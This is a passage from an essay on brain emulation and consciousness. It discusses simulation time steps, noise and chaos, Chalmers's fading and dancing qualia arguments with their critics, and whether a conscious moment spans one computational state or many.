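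If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, a spike occurs somewhere in the brain every hundredth of a nanosecond on average. The interval is this short because there are so many neurons, not because any one of them is that fast. A program that handled every spike one at a time would go through five billion of them in 50 milliseconds, a hundred times as many states as nanosecond steps would give. But if two spikes in distant neurons occur a hundredth of a nanosecond apart, the program can process them in either order and get the same result.

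Even a clock-driven program doesn't have to use one time step for everything. It can advance in steps of one millisecond and still record the time of each spike more precisely than that. It can also update slow processes less often. Sandberg and Bostrom note that calcium signals in glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, change over seconds or longer, and that gene expression takes minutes to hours.

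In principle, a computer could cover 50 milliseconds in a single step. For one integrate-and-fire neuron that does not fire in the meantime, the calculation is easy. If input i arrives at time tᵢ and raises the voltage by wᵢ, then:

V(50) = V(0) × e^(−50/τₘ) + Σ wᵢ × e^(−(50 − tᵢ)/τₘ)

This single large step avoids the mistake of the 50-millisecond bin because it accounts for when each input arrived. A similar function exists for a whole brain, at least if random events count as inputs. The function would compute the brain's state 50 milliseconds from now, given its current state and everything that reaches it in the meantime.

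Calculating the function is much harder, because most inputs to a neuron come from other neurons within the same 50 milliseconds. Whether one neuron fires depends on when the others fired, which may have depended on the first. Storing all the answers in advance is impractical, because even 300 neurons that could each only be on or off would have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any practical program would probably work through the intermediate events in some form, even if it stored only the final state.

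The computer would also have to wait until the 50 milliseconds were over before it had all the inputs, which is awkward for a brain that controls a living body. So Meeker's statement that a digital brain "would have to" go through many states describes a strong practical constraint, not a logical one. A functionalist might add that a machine that skipped the intermediate events would lack the brain's pattern of causes, but that requires an argument about which causes matter to experience.

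### Chaos and noise

No time step is short enough to make a simulated brain follow exactly the path the original would have taken. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its starting state grow into large differences later. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain's activity is chaotic too.

Shorter steps delay the divergence only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every 10 milliseconds. An error of one part in a billion would take 30 doublings, or 300 milliseconds, to become as large as the voltage itself. With Euler's method, making the step 1,000 times shorter makes the error about 1,000 times smaller, so it needs ten more doublings to reach the same size. Replacing microsecond steps with nanosecond steps would therefore keep the copy close to the brain's path for only another 100 milliseconds.

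But the original brain would not follow the same path twice either, because its synapses sometimes fail at random. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation behave as the original might have, given the same kind of noise and chaos. In practice, the copy should differ from the brain by no more than the brain's own activity differs between repeated trials. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the same standard, in which deviations below the brain's "noise floor" do not count against the copy.

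The copy needs noise to meet this standard. A neuron whose input stays just below the threshold will never fire in a program without noise, but in a brain a random fluctuation will occasionally make it fire. Sandberg and Bostrom think that ordinary computer-generated random numbers would be good enough. If the program adds a random kick to the voltage at every step, the size of the kicks must shrink with the square root of the step length, or shorter steps will make the neuron noisier.

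The brain's noise floor also limits how short a time step needs to be. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the variables in an emulation need no more precision than the brain's noise allows, and the same reasoning applies to errors from the time step. The table shows the largest error that Euler's method makes when simulating a voltage of 10 millivolts decaying with a time constant of 20 milliseconds.

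| Time step | Steps in 50 ms | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 50 | About 90 µV |
| 0.1 ms | 500 | About 9 µV |
| 1 µs | 50,000 | About 0.09 µV |
| 1 ns | 50,000,000 | About 0.00009 µV |

Recordings of the electrical field in brain tissue have a background noise of tens of microvolts. The electrodes sit outside the neurons, so this is only a rough guide to the noise inside one. If the noise inside is at least as large, a 0.1-millisecond step already keeps this model's error below the noise, and a shorter step gains very little.

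Very short steps can make a simulation less accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues base their estimates of computing power on 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits. With a microsecond step, the voltage in this example should fall by 0.005% at each step. That change is too small for 16-bit precision, so the computer would round the voltage back to its old value every time, and the voltage would never fall. Storing the voltage with more digits solves the problem but takes more memory.

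An error smaller than the noise can still matter if many neurons share it. Euler's method always makes the voltage fall slightly too fast, so neurons throughout the copy would tend to fire slightly too rarely. A neuron with thousands of inputs can average out much of their random noise, but not an error they all share. The programmer would have to remove the shared error with a better update rule or by adjusting the model's other settings.

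Averaging can also preserve timing differences much shorter than the step. In the earlier example, the brain located a sound by averaging 200 spikes whose arrival times varied independently by 100 microseconds. Rounding each spike to the nearest 0.1 milliseconds adds an error of about 29 microseconds, which raises the total variation per spike to √(100² + 29²), or about 104 microseconds. The average would then vary by 7.4 microseconds instead of 7.1. A copy with a 0.1-millisecond step might still hear the violin in the right place if its simulated neurons pool the spikes as well as real ones do.

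## Replacing the brain part by part in real time

A computer that replaces a whole brain at once only has to keep pace with a body. If neurons are replaced one at a time, each surrogate neuron (an artificial device that replaces one neuron among living ones) also has to keep pace with cells that respond within milliseconds. Gradual replacement matters to philosophers because it is the basis of the best-known argument that a computer with the brain's organisation would share the person's experiences.

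In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1980) used an early version of this thought experiment against Searle. He imagined chips gradually replacing a person's brain cells, each programmed to give the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaced. The person would keep talking as before, but if Searle was right that meaning depends on the brain's material, they would eventually stop meaning anything by their words. Pylyshyn found this view astonishing. He challenged Searle to name the level at which the material matters, whether cells, proteins or atoms, because a machine made from other materials could simulate that level too.

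Searle could accept this strange result because nobody would see or hear any difference. Chalmers made it harder to accept by asking what the person would experience during the replacement.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends organisational invariance, the principle that systems with the same fine-grained causal organisation have the same experiences. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He starts by supposing that the principle is false, and that a robot with silicon chips for neurons could have exactly his organisation but no experience at all. He then imagines a series of systems between himself and the robot:

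1. A chip replaces one neuron. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back into signals that the neighbouring cells can use.
2. A second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips no longer need converters between them, so a digital link takes their place.
3. The replacements continue until no neurons are left. The organisation stays the same throughout, and so does the behaviour.
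4. The first system in the series is watching a basketball game and enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms. The last, by assumption, experiences nothing. Somewhere in between, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.

If consciousness vanished suddenly during the replacement, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers says this would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know of, at an arbitrary point. One could also replace that neuron bit by bit, and then replacing a few molecules would end the experience.

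If experience fades, then someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees tepid pink where the uniforms are bright red and hears a distant rumble where the crowd is roaring. Joe still says that the colours are vivid and the noise is deafening. He is rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the robot is conscious.

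Searle imagined a patient who realises with horror that he is going blind, tries to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. The patient is right about his experience but can't report it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system corresponds to the horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced would have done.

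Chalmers presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. People with blindness denial already insist that they can see when they probably have no visual experience, but Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Ned Block objects that something is wrong with Joe, since his introspection is failing badly. Calling Joe healthy because he has a healthy person's organisation assumes that only organisation matters, which is the point in dispute.

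Mogensen offers a reply for someone who thinks that experience is a pattern of specifically *brain* activity. Partway through the series, there may be no fact about whether the mixture of cells and chips still counts as a brain. If so, there is also no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience in its place, such as seeing a pale pink uniform that he mistakes for a red one.

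This works only if experience depends on brain activity as a whole. Otherwise, a doctor who replaced just the visual areas would produce someone who still heard the game, saw nothing and failed to notice. It also requires that there be borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen shows that a biological view of consciousness can avoid implying that Joe is deluded, but that does not make the view true. The argument for organisational invariance is therefore somewhat weaker, but the principle could still be true.

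### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, the robot might have different experiences from Chalmers, such as seeing blue where he sees red. A gradual change from red to blue would not make anyone in the series wildly wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. Chalmers therefore uses a second argument.

He divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to turn one into the other, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. The doctor builds a chip circuit for the tenth of the brain replaced at that stage and installs it beside the living tissue as a backup, with a switch between them. The person looks at an apple and sees red while the neurons are in control. When the doctor flips the switch, the person sees blue, or at least a noticeably different colour. The doctor can flip it repeatedly,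 making the colour change back and forth before the person's eyes.

But the chips do the same job as the neurons, so the person won't gasp, comment or even lose concentration. Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that someone could stare at an apple while their experience of it changed from red to blue and not notice. He adds that if physical changes that preserve the brain's organisation could alter experience, the colours we see might be shifting constantly, because the molecules in a living brain never stay the same.

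The argument has gaps, most of which Chalmers acknowledges. It does not rule out differences too slight to notice, or perhaps changes at the edge of vision where the person is not paying attention. It also works only if the backup runs at the same speed as the tissue it replaces. Mogensen notes that Chalmers once considered dancing qualia the stronger of the two arguments but later came to prefer fading qualia.

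### What "fine enough" implies about time

Organisational invariance applies to systems that share their organisation "at a fine enough grain". For Chalmers, an organisation consists of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's state depends on inputs and on the previous states of all the components. The grain is fine enough if it determines how the system would behave in any situation. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser level might be too.

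These rules specify which state follows which, but not how quickly. Speed still matters because it affects behaviour. A goalkeeper who makes the right move half a second late does not have the same behavioural dispositions as one who makes it on time. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that timing is part of what makes a behaviour what it is, and that many mental states do their job only if they stay synchronised with other processes or with the environment.

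The requirement can be very demanding. If a copy of one of Thavam's trained listeners could not match the 7-microsecond threshold, it would lack one of the listener's dispositions, so it would not share the listener's organisation at a fine enough grain.

But the clause constrains only timing that could show up in behaviour. Suppose one computer spreads its calculations evenly over each millisecond, while another does them in a quick burst and then waits. If both compute the same states and send the same commands to the muscles at the same moments, no behaviour could distinguish them. Organisational invariance then implies that they have the same experiences despite their different physical timing.

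Chalmers does not require the copy to run at the brain's speed either. He admits that we couldn't expect a circuit from a much slower system to work in a normal brain, but suggests speeding the system up before making the switch. He says this leaves open, at most, the possibility that a change of speed could change experience, and that it would be odd if speed were the only thing that could.

### Keeping time with living neighbours

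A computer that has replaced the whole brain could in principle cover 50 milliseconds in a single step, but a surrogate neuron has to send each signal at the right physical time. Its living neighbours need its signals during those 50 milliseconds, and a late spike can do harm.

Suppose a surrogate belongs to a loop of neurons that oscillates at 40 cycles a second, a typical gamma rhythm. If the surrogate responds 5 milliseconds late, its signal is a fifth of the 25-millisecond cycle behind, and a fifth of 360 degrees is 72 degrees. For a rhythm of frequency f and a delay δ:

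phase shift = 360° × f × δ

If the signal rises and falls smoothly, the cosine of this angle gives the share that still reinforces the rhythm.

| Delay | Shift at 10 cycles a second | Shift at 40 cycles a second | Share that reinforces the 40-cycle rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0.4° | 1.4° | Almost 100% |
| 1 ms | 3.6° | 14.4° | 97% |
| 5 ms | 18° | 72° | 31% |
| 12.5 ms | 45° | 180° | −100% |

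If a surrogate neuron responds 5 milliseconds late, less than a third of its signal supports the rhythm, and at 12.5 milliseconds its signal directly opposes the rhythm. One late neuron among thousands would make little difference, but if all the surrogates were late, the rhythm would change. In the simplest loop, where a signal takes one cycle to go round, an extra 5 milliseconds per trip would slow the oscillation from 40 cycles a second to 33.

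A late signal can keep a neuron from firing even without a rhythm. If the two inputs to the earlier model neuron should arrive together but a surrogate delays one by 5 milliseconds, the gap is too long and the neuron does not fire. Delays also add up, so a signal that passes through ten surrogates, each adding half a millisecond, arrives 5 milliseconds late.

Signals take time to cross a synapse, so a replacement chip need not respond instantly. If it finishes its calculation before the real signal would have crossed, it can wait and send its own at the proper time. The shortest synaptic delay is 150 microseconds, or 150,000 cycles for a chip with a one-nanosecond clock cycle. A time step of a tenth of a millisecond would also fit within that delay. The timing requirement therefore justifies short steps, but not steps nearly as short as Meeker's billionth of a second.

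The need for precise physical timing gradually disappears as the replacement proceeds. Once chips have replaced both neurons at a connection, the program only has to record that a spike arrives at, say, 3.2 milliseconds of simulated time. The computer can work this out slightly before or after 3.2 milliseconds of physical time, provided that it gets the order of events right and keeps up overall.

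How soon this happens depends on the order of replacement. Suppose each neuron receives 10,000 inputs and the doctor chooses neurons at random. When 99% of the brain is silicon, a typical surrogate still receives signals from 100 living cells. At 99.99%, only about 37% of the surrogates have no living inputs. If the doctor instead works region by region, many surrogates deep inside a finished region will be free of the requirement much earlier, but those with long-range connections will not.

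When no living neurons remain, physical timing matters only at the senses and muscles. Delaying every command to the muscles by 5 milliseconds would delay the patient's voice as much as standing 1.7 metres further from the listener. Any delay in the signals from the ears would have to be equal on both sides, because the patient locates sounds partly by the difference in arrival time between the ears.

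While part of the biological brain is still alive, gradual replacement supports the claim that a digital brain needs many states per conscious moment. Once the whole brain has been replaced, any reason for short time steps has to come from the simulation itself.

Real time also limits the argument's reach. Chalmers extends it by imagining the neurons replaced by tiny people, each doing the job of one neuron. They gradually take over one another's tasks until one person does everything from written records, much as a single processor might simulate every neuron in turn. Simulating 100 billion neurons in steps of a tenth of a millisecond requires a million billion updates for each second of brain activity. At one update a second, this would take about 32 million years. No living tissue or normal body could last that long, so the process has to include a change of speed, and the argument then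 depends on Chalmers's claim that speed alone makes no difference.

### Whether a chip could do the job

Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman objected in 2012 that a true surrogate for a neuron would have to be so like a cell that it could hardly be called a chip. A neuron affects its neighbours through its shape and chemistry as well as its spikes. After releasing a neurotransmitter, it may take some of it back up, and if a surrogate didn't do this, its neighbours would respond for too long. Many neurons also have gap junctions, which are channels that directly connect the insides of two cells. Current flows through these whenever the cells' voltages differ, without the synaptic delay that would give a chip time to calculate.

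Cao makes a related argument that the brain's metabolism and signalling are too closely intertwined to separate neurons exchanging spikes from the rest of the brain keeping them alive. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide diffuses through the tissue and affects cells that share no synapse. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. Some dendrites release neurotransmitter without the whole neuron firing. Changes a cell makes to itself also have to count as part of its output, because they affect how it will respond next time. The more of these jobs a replacement has to do, the fewer materials could do them all.

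Her case is a particular problem for gradual replacement because neurons depend on their surroundings. Neurons grown in a dish develop unusual receptors because they don't get the normal growth factors. A surrogate that sent perfectly timed spikes but no growth factors might therefore slowly change its living neighbours, and with them the person's behaviour.

Functionalists usually reply that practical difficulties do not defeat an argument about what is possible. Chalmers says that even if a surrogate could not fit inside the skull, gradual replacement must be possible between *some* pairs of systems, and it would be arbitrary for organisational invariance to hold only for those. The principle is conditional, as Mogensen also points out. If two systems share an organisation, they share their experiences. If silicon cannot do a neuron's job, no silicon system has the brain's organisation,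 and the principle does not apply. Cao agrees that nothing in her case conflicts with the principle.

This reply protects the principle of organisational invariance, but the principle gives the doctor's patient no reason to expect to wake up unless a computer can have the brain's organisation, which Cao doubts. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, and a surrogate among living cells has very little time or space for it. If a copy needed that much detail throughout, Cao suggests, the laws of nature, and not just the limits of engineering, might rule it out in the time and space available.

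The biological objections are weaker against the finished computer than against the surrogates. The surrogates need much of the chemistry only because their neighbours are living neurons. Once those neurons have been replaced, there is no neurotransmitter to take back up, and the program can represent nitric oxide as a set of concentrations. The computer would still have to account for some chemicals from the body. Caffeine, for example, keeps people awake by blocking the brain's receptors for adenosine. For coffee to have the same effect on the patient, the computer would need a caffeine sensor and a model of caffeine's effects, which seems manageable. Nobody yet knows how much chemical detail is needed to reproduce behaviour, so it is unclear whether a computer could calculate it all quickly enough.

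A surrogate that only has to work for a short time would also be much less demanding to build than a permanent replacement, though it might still be impossible. Cao accepts that a copy meant to match the brain for a few hundred milliseconds might not need to include learning, though faster kinds of adaptation could still matter. A dancing qualia experiment might be over in a minute, so the surrogate would need the right spikes and fast chemistry but could omit most of the processes that keep a brain healthy for years.

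### Switching faster than a conscious moment

Suppose the doctor flips the dancing qualia switch every 10 milliseconds. A conscious moment of 50 milliseconds would then include five alternating stretches of neuron and chip activity. The person would not report anything unusual, because the two circuits do the same job. The person's reports would also be the same if the doctor flipped the switch once an hour.

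The switching speed affects how surprising the silence is. At 10 milliseconds per flip, it is not surprising, since people regularly miss changes that brief. If an experience needs 50 milliseconds of one kind of activity, there may not even be a red or a blue experience to notice. The argument therefore works better with slow switching. The doctor should leave the switch in each position for perhaps ten seconds, longer than most estimates of the specious present, so that an attentive person has ample time to notice the colour.

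The flip must be fast, because if the rest of the brain received no signals from either circuit for 50 milliseconds, the person might see a flicker and say so. The incoming circuit must also be in the right state. Chalmers suggests feeding both circuits the same inputs all along so that their states develop together. Neurons and synapses are noisy, so the two circuits would still not produce identical spikes, and his claim that everything continues precisely as if nobody had touched the switch is too strong. But if the mismatch is no larger than the brain's ordinary variation, the person will have no more reason to remark on the moment of the flip than on any other.

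Brief interruptions are a bigger problem for one of Chalmers's arguments against suddenly disappearing qualia. He says it would be bizarre if switching one neuron back and forth made a whole field of experience blink on and off. Mogensen replies that experience may already come in discrete frames, with gaps that nobody would notice because nobody is conscious during them. Rapid blinking might therefore be less bizarre than it sounds, but this doesn't answer the objection that sudden disappearance would require a jump in the laws of nature.

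Some critics think that even slow switching would go unnoticed. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that introspection could miss a real difference in experience. This is reasonable, since the thought experiment guarantees that no process in the brain responds to the difference. But it means accepting that careful attention can miss a change from red to blue.

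Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let’s Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers’ Dancing Qualia Argument*, object that Chalmers confuses a change in experience with the experience of a change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, the person must remember that it was red. Remembering a colour uses some of the same visual areas as seeing one, and the switch has just replaced those areas with chips. If the chips produce blue when the person looks at the apple, they will also produce blue when the person remembers it, so the apple will seem to have been blue all along. They also imagine replacing the whole brain in an instant with a silicon copy. The copy would be in exactly the same state if the original had never existed, so it is hard to see how it could detect a difference from the original's experience.

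Whether this objection works depends partly on how long an experience lasts. Suppose a single experience physically takes a second, and the doctor flips the switch halfway through. The first half happened in the neurons and was red, while the second half is blue. Both colours belong to the same experience, so the person should not need memory to be aware of the change, and failing to notice it would be as strange as Chalmers says. But if an experience happens all at once and merely represents the past second, the circuit active at that point determines the colour for the whole second, so there is no change to notice. Dancing qualia are therefore harder to dismiss if an experience takes time, and Meeker's argument also assumes that it does.

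## Whether a conscious moment is one machine state or many

Meeker was answering people on the Everything List who took each complete state of a digital brain to be an observer moment. On this one-state reading, a patient whose new brain has a time step of 0.1 milliseconds would have 10,000 observer moments a second. Meeker's alternative, the run reading, is that a moment corresponds to a long run of states, such as the 500 in 50 milliseconds.

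Saying yes to the doctor doesn't commit the patient to either reading. Marchal's hypothesis is about which systems would have the patient's experiences, and a machine could have all of them whether each conscious moment is one machine state or a run of states. Standish describes computationalism as the thesis that minds are computational *processes*. This fits the run reading slightly better, since a process normally takes more than one state, but the choice of word is weak evidence.

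Marchal also concludes that the appearance of matter emerges from consciousness. If he is right, physical time is presumably not basic either, so the fact that 500 states take 50 milliseconds of physical time could not explain why they form one moment. The explanation would have to come from features of the computation itself, such as what each state contains and how it leads to the next.

### Moments as recurring patterns

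Johnathan Corgan replied to Meeker on the list with a variant of the run reading. He suggested that the brain keeps repeating a similar pattern of firing until a strong enough input shifts it to a different one. Each pattern is an attractor, either a limit cycle, which repeats exactly, or a chaotic attractor, which follows a similar path each time without repeating exactly. Corgan proposed that an observer moment is a trajectory through one of these patterns, though he thought only some would be conscious. Meeker said this matched his own intuition.

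Corgan agrees with Meeker that a moment takes many states, but his proposal makes moments discrete again, because rapid transitions separate one pattern from the next. It also leaves the length of a moment unclear. If a pattern repeats every 25 milliseconds and lasts for 400, one cycle contains 250 time steps and the full 400 milliseconds contain 4,000. If one cycle is enough for the experience, the person has much the same experience 16 times in a row. If the experience requires the pattern's whole duration, its length depends on when the next strong input arrives.

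An experience that changes continuously, such as hearing a siren rise in pitch, is harder to fit into this picture because the activity may never repeat. Corgan could say that the recurring pattern represents the rise itself. He called this a working hypothesis and gave no measurements to support it. In Herzog's two-stage model, percepts also form when brain activity settles into an attractor, but a percept might still last only an instant. Attractors alone are therefore not evidence for the run reading.

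### Three models of how experience spans time

Whether one machine state could be enough for a conscious moment depends on how people experience change. Someone who hears a singer go from *do* to *re* to *mi* seems to hear the notes follow one another, even though *do* is over by the time *mi* begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) groups philosophers' explanations of this experience into three models.

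On the cinematic model, experience is a rapid series of snapshots, none of which contains movement or succession. Thomas Reid held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century. He thought the senses reveal only the present moment, so strictly speaking, nobody can see a body move without the help of memory. Philippe Chuard, a present-day defender of the model, accepts that people *seem* to perceive change. He explains this by their memories of earlier snapshots and their inability to notice small gaps between snapshots.

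The usual objection to the snapshot view, which philosophers trace to James, is that having one feeling after another is different from feeling that one follows the other. Barry Dainton illustrates it with five people beside a tennis court who each open their eyes for an instant, one after another. Together they have a succession of five experiences, but none of them sees the ball move. Dainton thinks a series of snapshots in one person would be just as disconnected. But the five people can't remember one another's glimpses, whereas each of a person's snapshots could come with memories of the previous ones. *Atomism and the Contents of Experience* (2014) defends the view against this objection.

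Films support the cinematic model less than one might expect. They show that still pictures can cause an experience of motion, but not that still experiences can add up to one. The waterfall illusion may support the model better. After staring at a waterfall, people who look at the bank beside it see the bank move upwards without seeming to change position. Robin Le Poidevin suggests that a separate mechanism in the visual system registers pure motion, which could make even a momentary snapshot seem to move. Critics reply that the illusory movement still seems to last for a while, and that vision is only one of the ways people experience change.

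On the retentional model, an experience that may itself be momentary represents events spread over time. Edmund Husserl, whose account is the best known, held that a listener who hears *mi* also retains *re* as just past and *do* as slightly further past, and has some expectation of what will come next. In Rick Grush's modern version, the brain keeps estimating how events have unfolded over a short interval and can revise the whole estimate when new signals arrive.

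On the extensional model, an experience of change itself takes time. William Stern argued in 1897 that psychologists had accepted as dogma that the parts of a single experience must all exist at the same moment. He thought that *do*, *re* and *mi* could belong to one experience even though we hear each note at a different time. Bertrand Russell, John Foster and Dainton later defended versions of this view. Dainton calls the relation that joins the parts co-consciousness, and he thinks nothing simpler explains it. Simon Prosser finds this mysterious. He is not sure what it would be like for two of his experiences to be joined across time, other than having the earlier one in short-term memory during the later one.

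How long an experience takes is different from how much time it covers. The table gives versions of each model for a digital brain that runs at normal speed with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds.

| Version | What one experience covers | Physical time it takes | Computed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematic, momentary | An instant | An instant | 1 |
| Cinematic, with frames of 100 ms | A static scene | 100 ms | 1,000 |
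| Retentional, momentary | The past second | An instant | 1 |
| Retentional, with a brief duration | The past second | 10 ms, for illustration | 100 |
| Extensional | One second | One second | 10,000 |

The 100-millisecond frames come from Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who describe the stream of consciousness in integrated information theory as a discrete succession of snapshots of about that length. The brief duration in the fourth row reflects a concession by some retentional theorists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, they accept that an experience of change must take some time because brain processes do, but they deny that it contains shorter experiences as parts. Such an experience would still span many machine states, so Meeker could be right that a conscious moment does so even if the extensional model is false.

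### How one state can carry a melody

Under the momentary retentional model, Meeker can't infer how many states a thought takes from how slow thought is. If each state represents the last second of the melody, the next state will represent almost the same second. The patient would have no new thought from one state to the next, even though each state was enough for the whole experience.

A simple model shows how a single state could represent a melody. Suppose that each note sets off activity in its own group of simulated neurons. The activity, x, starts at 1 and fades with a time constant τ of 300 milliseconds, so the time since the note began is:

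t = −τ × ln x

If the notes begin 300 milliseconds apart, then when *mi* begins, the activity for *do* is 0.14, for *re* 0.37 and for *mi* 1. The computer holds all three numbers in memory at the same time step, and they are enough to work out which notes sounded, in what order and roughly how long ago.

Information about the past need not produce an experience of it. Tree rings record a century of weather, but nobody thinks the tree experiences the century. A representation of the past also has to affect what a person notices, remembers and says. In *Explanation in theories of the specious present*, Valtteri Arstila objects that theories on which experience has temporally extended content don't explain how that content produces an experience of change. A functionalist would probably point to the content's effects, such as enabling the person to hum a tune back or flinch when a note comes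 late.

Geoffrey Lee argues for a view of this kind in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*. He argues that the way the brain represents time supports treating experiences of change as "temporally unstructured atoms". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reasoning is that information about what someone has just perceived can affect their thinking only if it is still present, alongside the newer information, when the thinking happens.

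This reasoning is even stronger for a digital brain than for a living one, because the program calculates each new state from the current state and any new input. If *do* affects what the patient says after hearing *mi*, the current state must contain some trace of it, perhaps a fading voltage, a changed synapse or a spike in transit. The patient cannot use any information about earlier states that is missing from the current one.

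Gerardo Viera (2019), in *The fragmentary model of temporal experience and the mirroring constraint*, thinks that both sides generalise too much. Damage or drugs can disrupt some kinds of timing without affecting others. Psilocybin, for instance, impairs time perception over periods longer than two seconds but not shorter ones. He concludes that different mechanisms produce different kinds of temporal experience, and that the extensional model may be right about some kinds and the retentional model about others. If so, the same digital brain could need a series of states for one experience and a single state for another.

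For intervals of less than a second within one sense, Viera favours the extensional model, because the brain seems to keep time through processes themselves spread out in time. Ripples on a lake are an analogy, since they carry information about how long ago a pebble fell in. But a single photograph of the ripples would carry that information too, so the example also fits an experience that depends on one state. Viera's evidence against the extensional model comes from people who pressed a button and then saw a flash after a short delay. The two events could seem closer together than they were, and sometimes in the wrong order. This refutes only a strict version of the model, on which the order of events in an experience must always match their order in the world.

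Rashbrook Cooper argues that the retentional model cannot account for two features of perception together. What people perceive seems present to them, and they cannot distinguish when their experience occurs from when its object seems to occur. If a single state at the end of the phrase presents *do* as past, the experience and its object seem to occur at different times. If it presents *do* as present, *do* should seem to sound at the same time as *mi*, like a chord. A defender could answer that the state represents only the order of the notes, as a musical score does, without marking any as past or present. The objection also relies on people's introspective judgements about very short intervals, and those judgements may be unreliable.

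### Overlap gives the order but not the direction

Suppose now that the run reading is correct and each moment takes 500 states. Meeker pointed out that such runs can overlap. If two runs start j steps apart, they share:

- 500 − j states, if j is less than 500
- no states, if j is 500 or more

Runs that start one step apart share 499 states, and runs that start 250 steps apart share half. The more states two runs share, the closer together their moments are. If run A shares 499 states with run B, B shares 499 with run C, and A shares only 498 with C, then B lies between A and C. One could use these overlaps to reconstruct the patient's whole stream of consciousness from a shuffled set of runs, provided that no state ever recurred.

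But overlap alone wouldn't show which end of the line came first, because reversing the line leaves every overlap the same. The same overlaps fit a patient who hears *do*, *re*, *mi* just as well as one who hears *mi*, *re*, *do*. Dainton's theory has the same problem, because if *do* is co-conscious with *re*, then *re* is co-conscious with *do*. He adds that experiences have a built-in flow from earlier to later, which supplies a direction but does not explain it.

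For a digital brain, the program's update rule can give the series of states a direction. Suppose a simulated neuron returns to 0 whenever its voltage passes 1, and it receives an input of 0.6. Whether its voltage was 0.5 or 0.9 beforehand, it fires and returns to 0. The rule leads from either voltage to the next state, but no rule leads from 0 back to the correct earlier voltage. A reversed series of states would therefore not follow the program.

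The traces in each state could also determine the direction, since a state that contains a fading trace of *re* must come after *re*. However, anyone who uses the traces to order the runs accepts that a single state can represent which note came first. They can still deny that this is enough for an experience, but they need another reason to think that the experience requires the whole run.

### How many moments in a second

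If every run of 500 states counts as a moment, a new moment begins at every time step, so the patient has 10,000 moments a second, as many as if each state were a moment. With Meeker's own time step of a billionth of a second, there would be a billion moments a second, which is the result he set out to avoid.

Separate overlapping moments would also seem to repeat their contents. A click that registers in only one state belongs to 500 runs, so we might expect the patient to hear it 500 times. J. D. Mabbott raised this problem for C. D. Broad, who held that people have a continuous series of momentary acts of awareness, each of which takes in a short stretch of time. Many of these acts would take in the same flash. Mabbott objected that nothing in his experience confirmed such repetition, and that it would make music and speech extremely hard to follow.

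Russell and Foster had a good answer to the objection that the extensional model counts the same experience more than once. When someone hears *do* followed by *re*, and *re* followed by *mi*, the two experiences share a part, the experience of *re*, which happens only once. Similarly, a meal at noon falls within many overlapping one-hour stretches, but it is still one meal. So the patient hears the click only once, even though 500 runs contain it.

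This answer isn't available on the momentary retentional model, because each state has its own representation of *re*. Husserl could say that later states represent *re* as further in the past, so the listener does not hear it sound again. But the listener would still have 10,000 complete experiences a second, each including *re*. The run reading requires fewer experiences, because one experience of *re* can belong to many overlapping moments.

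Counting overlapping runs of machine states does not measure how much experience there is, because the runs are no more separate than the overlapping one-hour stretches of a day. The number of runs also depends on the time step the programmer chooses. If the step is one millisecond, 1,000 runs begin every second, compared with 10,000 if it is a tenth of a millisecond. If both programs copy the brain closely enough for the patient's experiences to be the same, the extra 9,000 runs cannot be extra experiences. Counting single states has the same problem. An argument that counts observer moments therefore needs some other way to divide up the stream of experience.

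Michael Tye suggests that a whole period of consciousness, from waking until the next loss of consciousness, is a single experience. Tim Bayne points out that this fits badly with Tye's other view that the contents of an experience are available for reasoning, because nobody has a whole day's experience available for reasoning. A shorter experience could meet this condition, but something has to determine where it begins and ends.

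Michael Timothy Bennett, in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, gives two mathematical ways to mark out such units. One is a sliding window, which has a fixed length and moves forward by a fixed number of steps, its stride. For windows of 500 states:

| Stride | Windows per second | States shared with the next window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 499 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 500 | 20 | 0 |

A stride of 500 states gives a plausible 20 moments a second with no repetition, but there are 500 ways to place the boundaries, depending on where the first window starts. Some physical event in the brain, such as Corgan's transitions or the peak of a rhythm, would have to determine where the boundaries fall.

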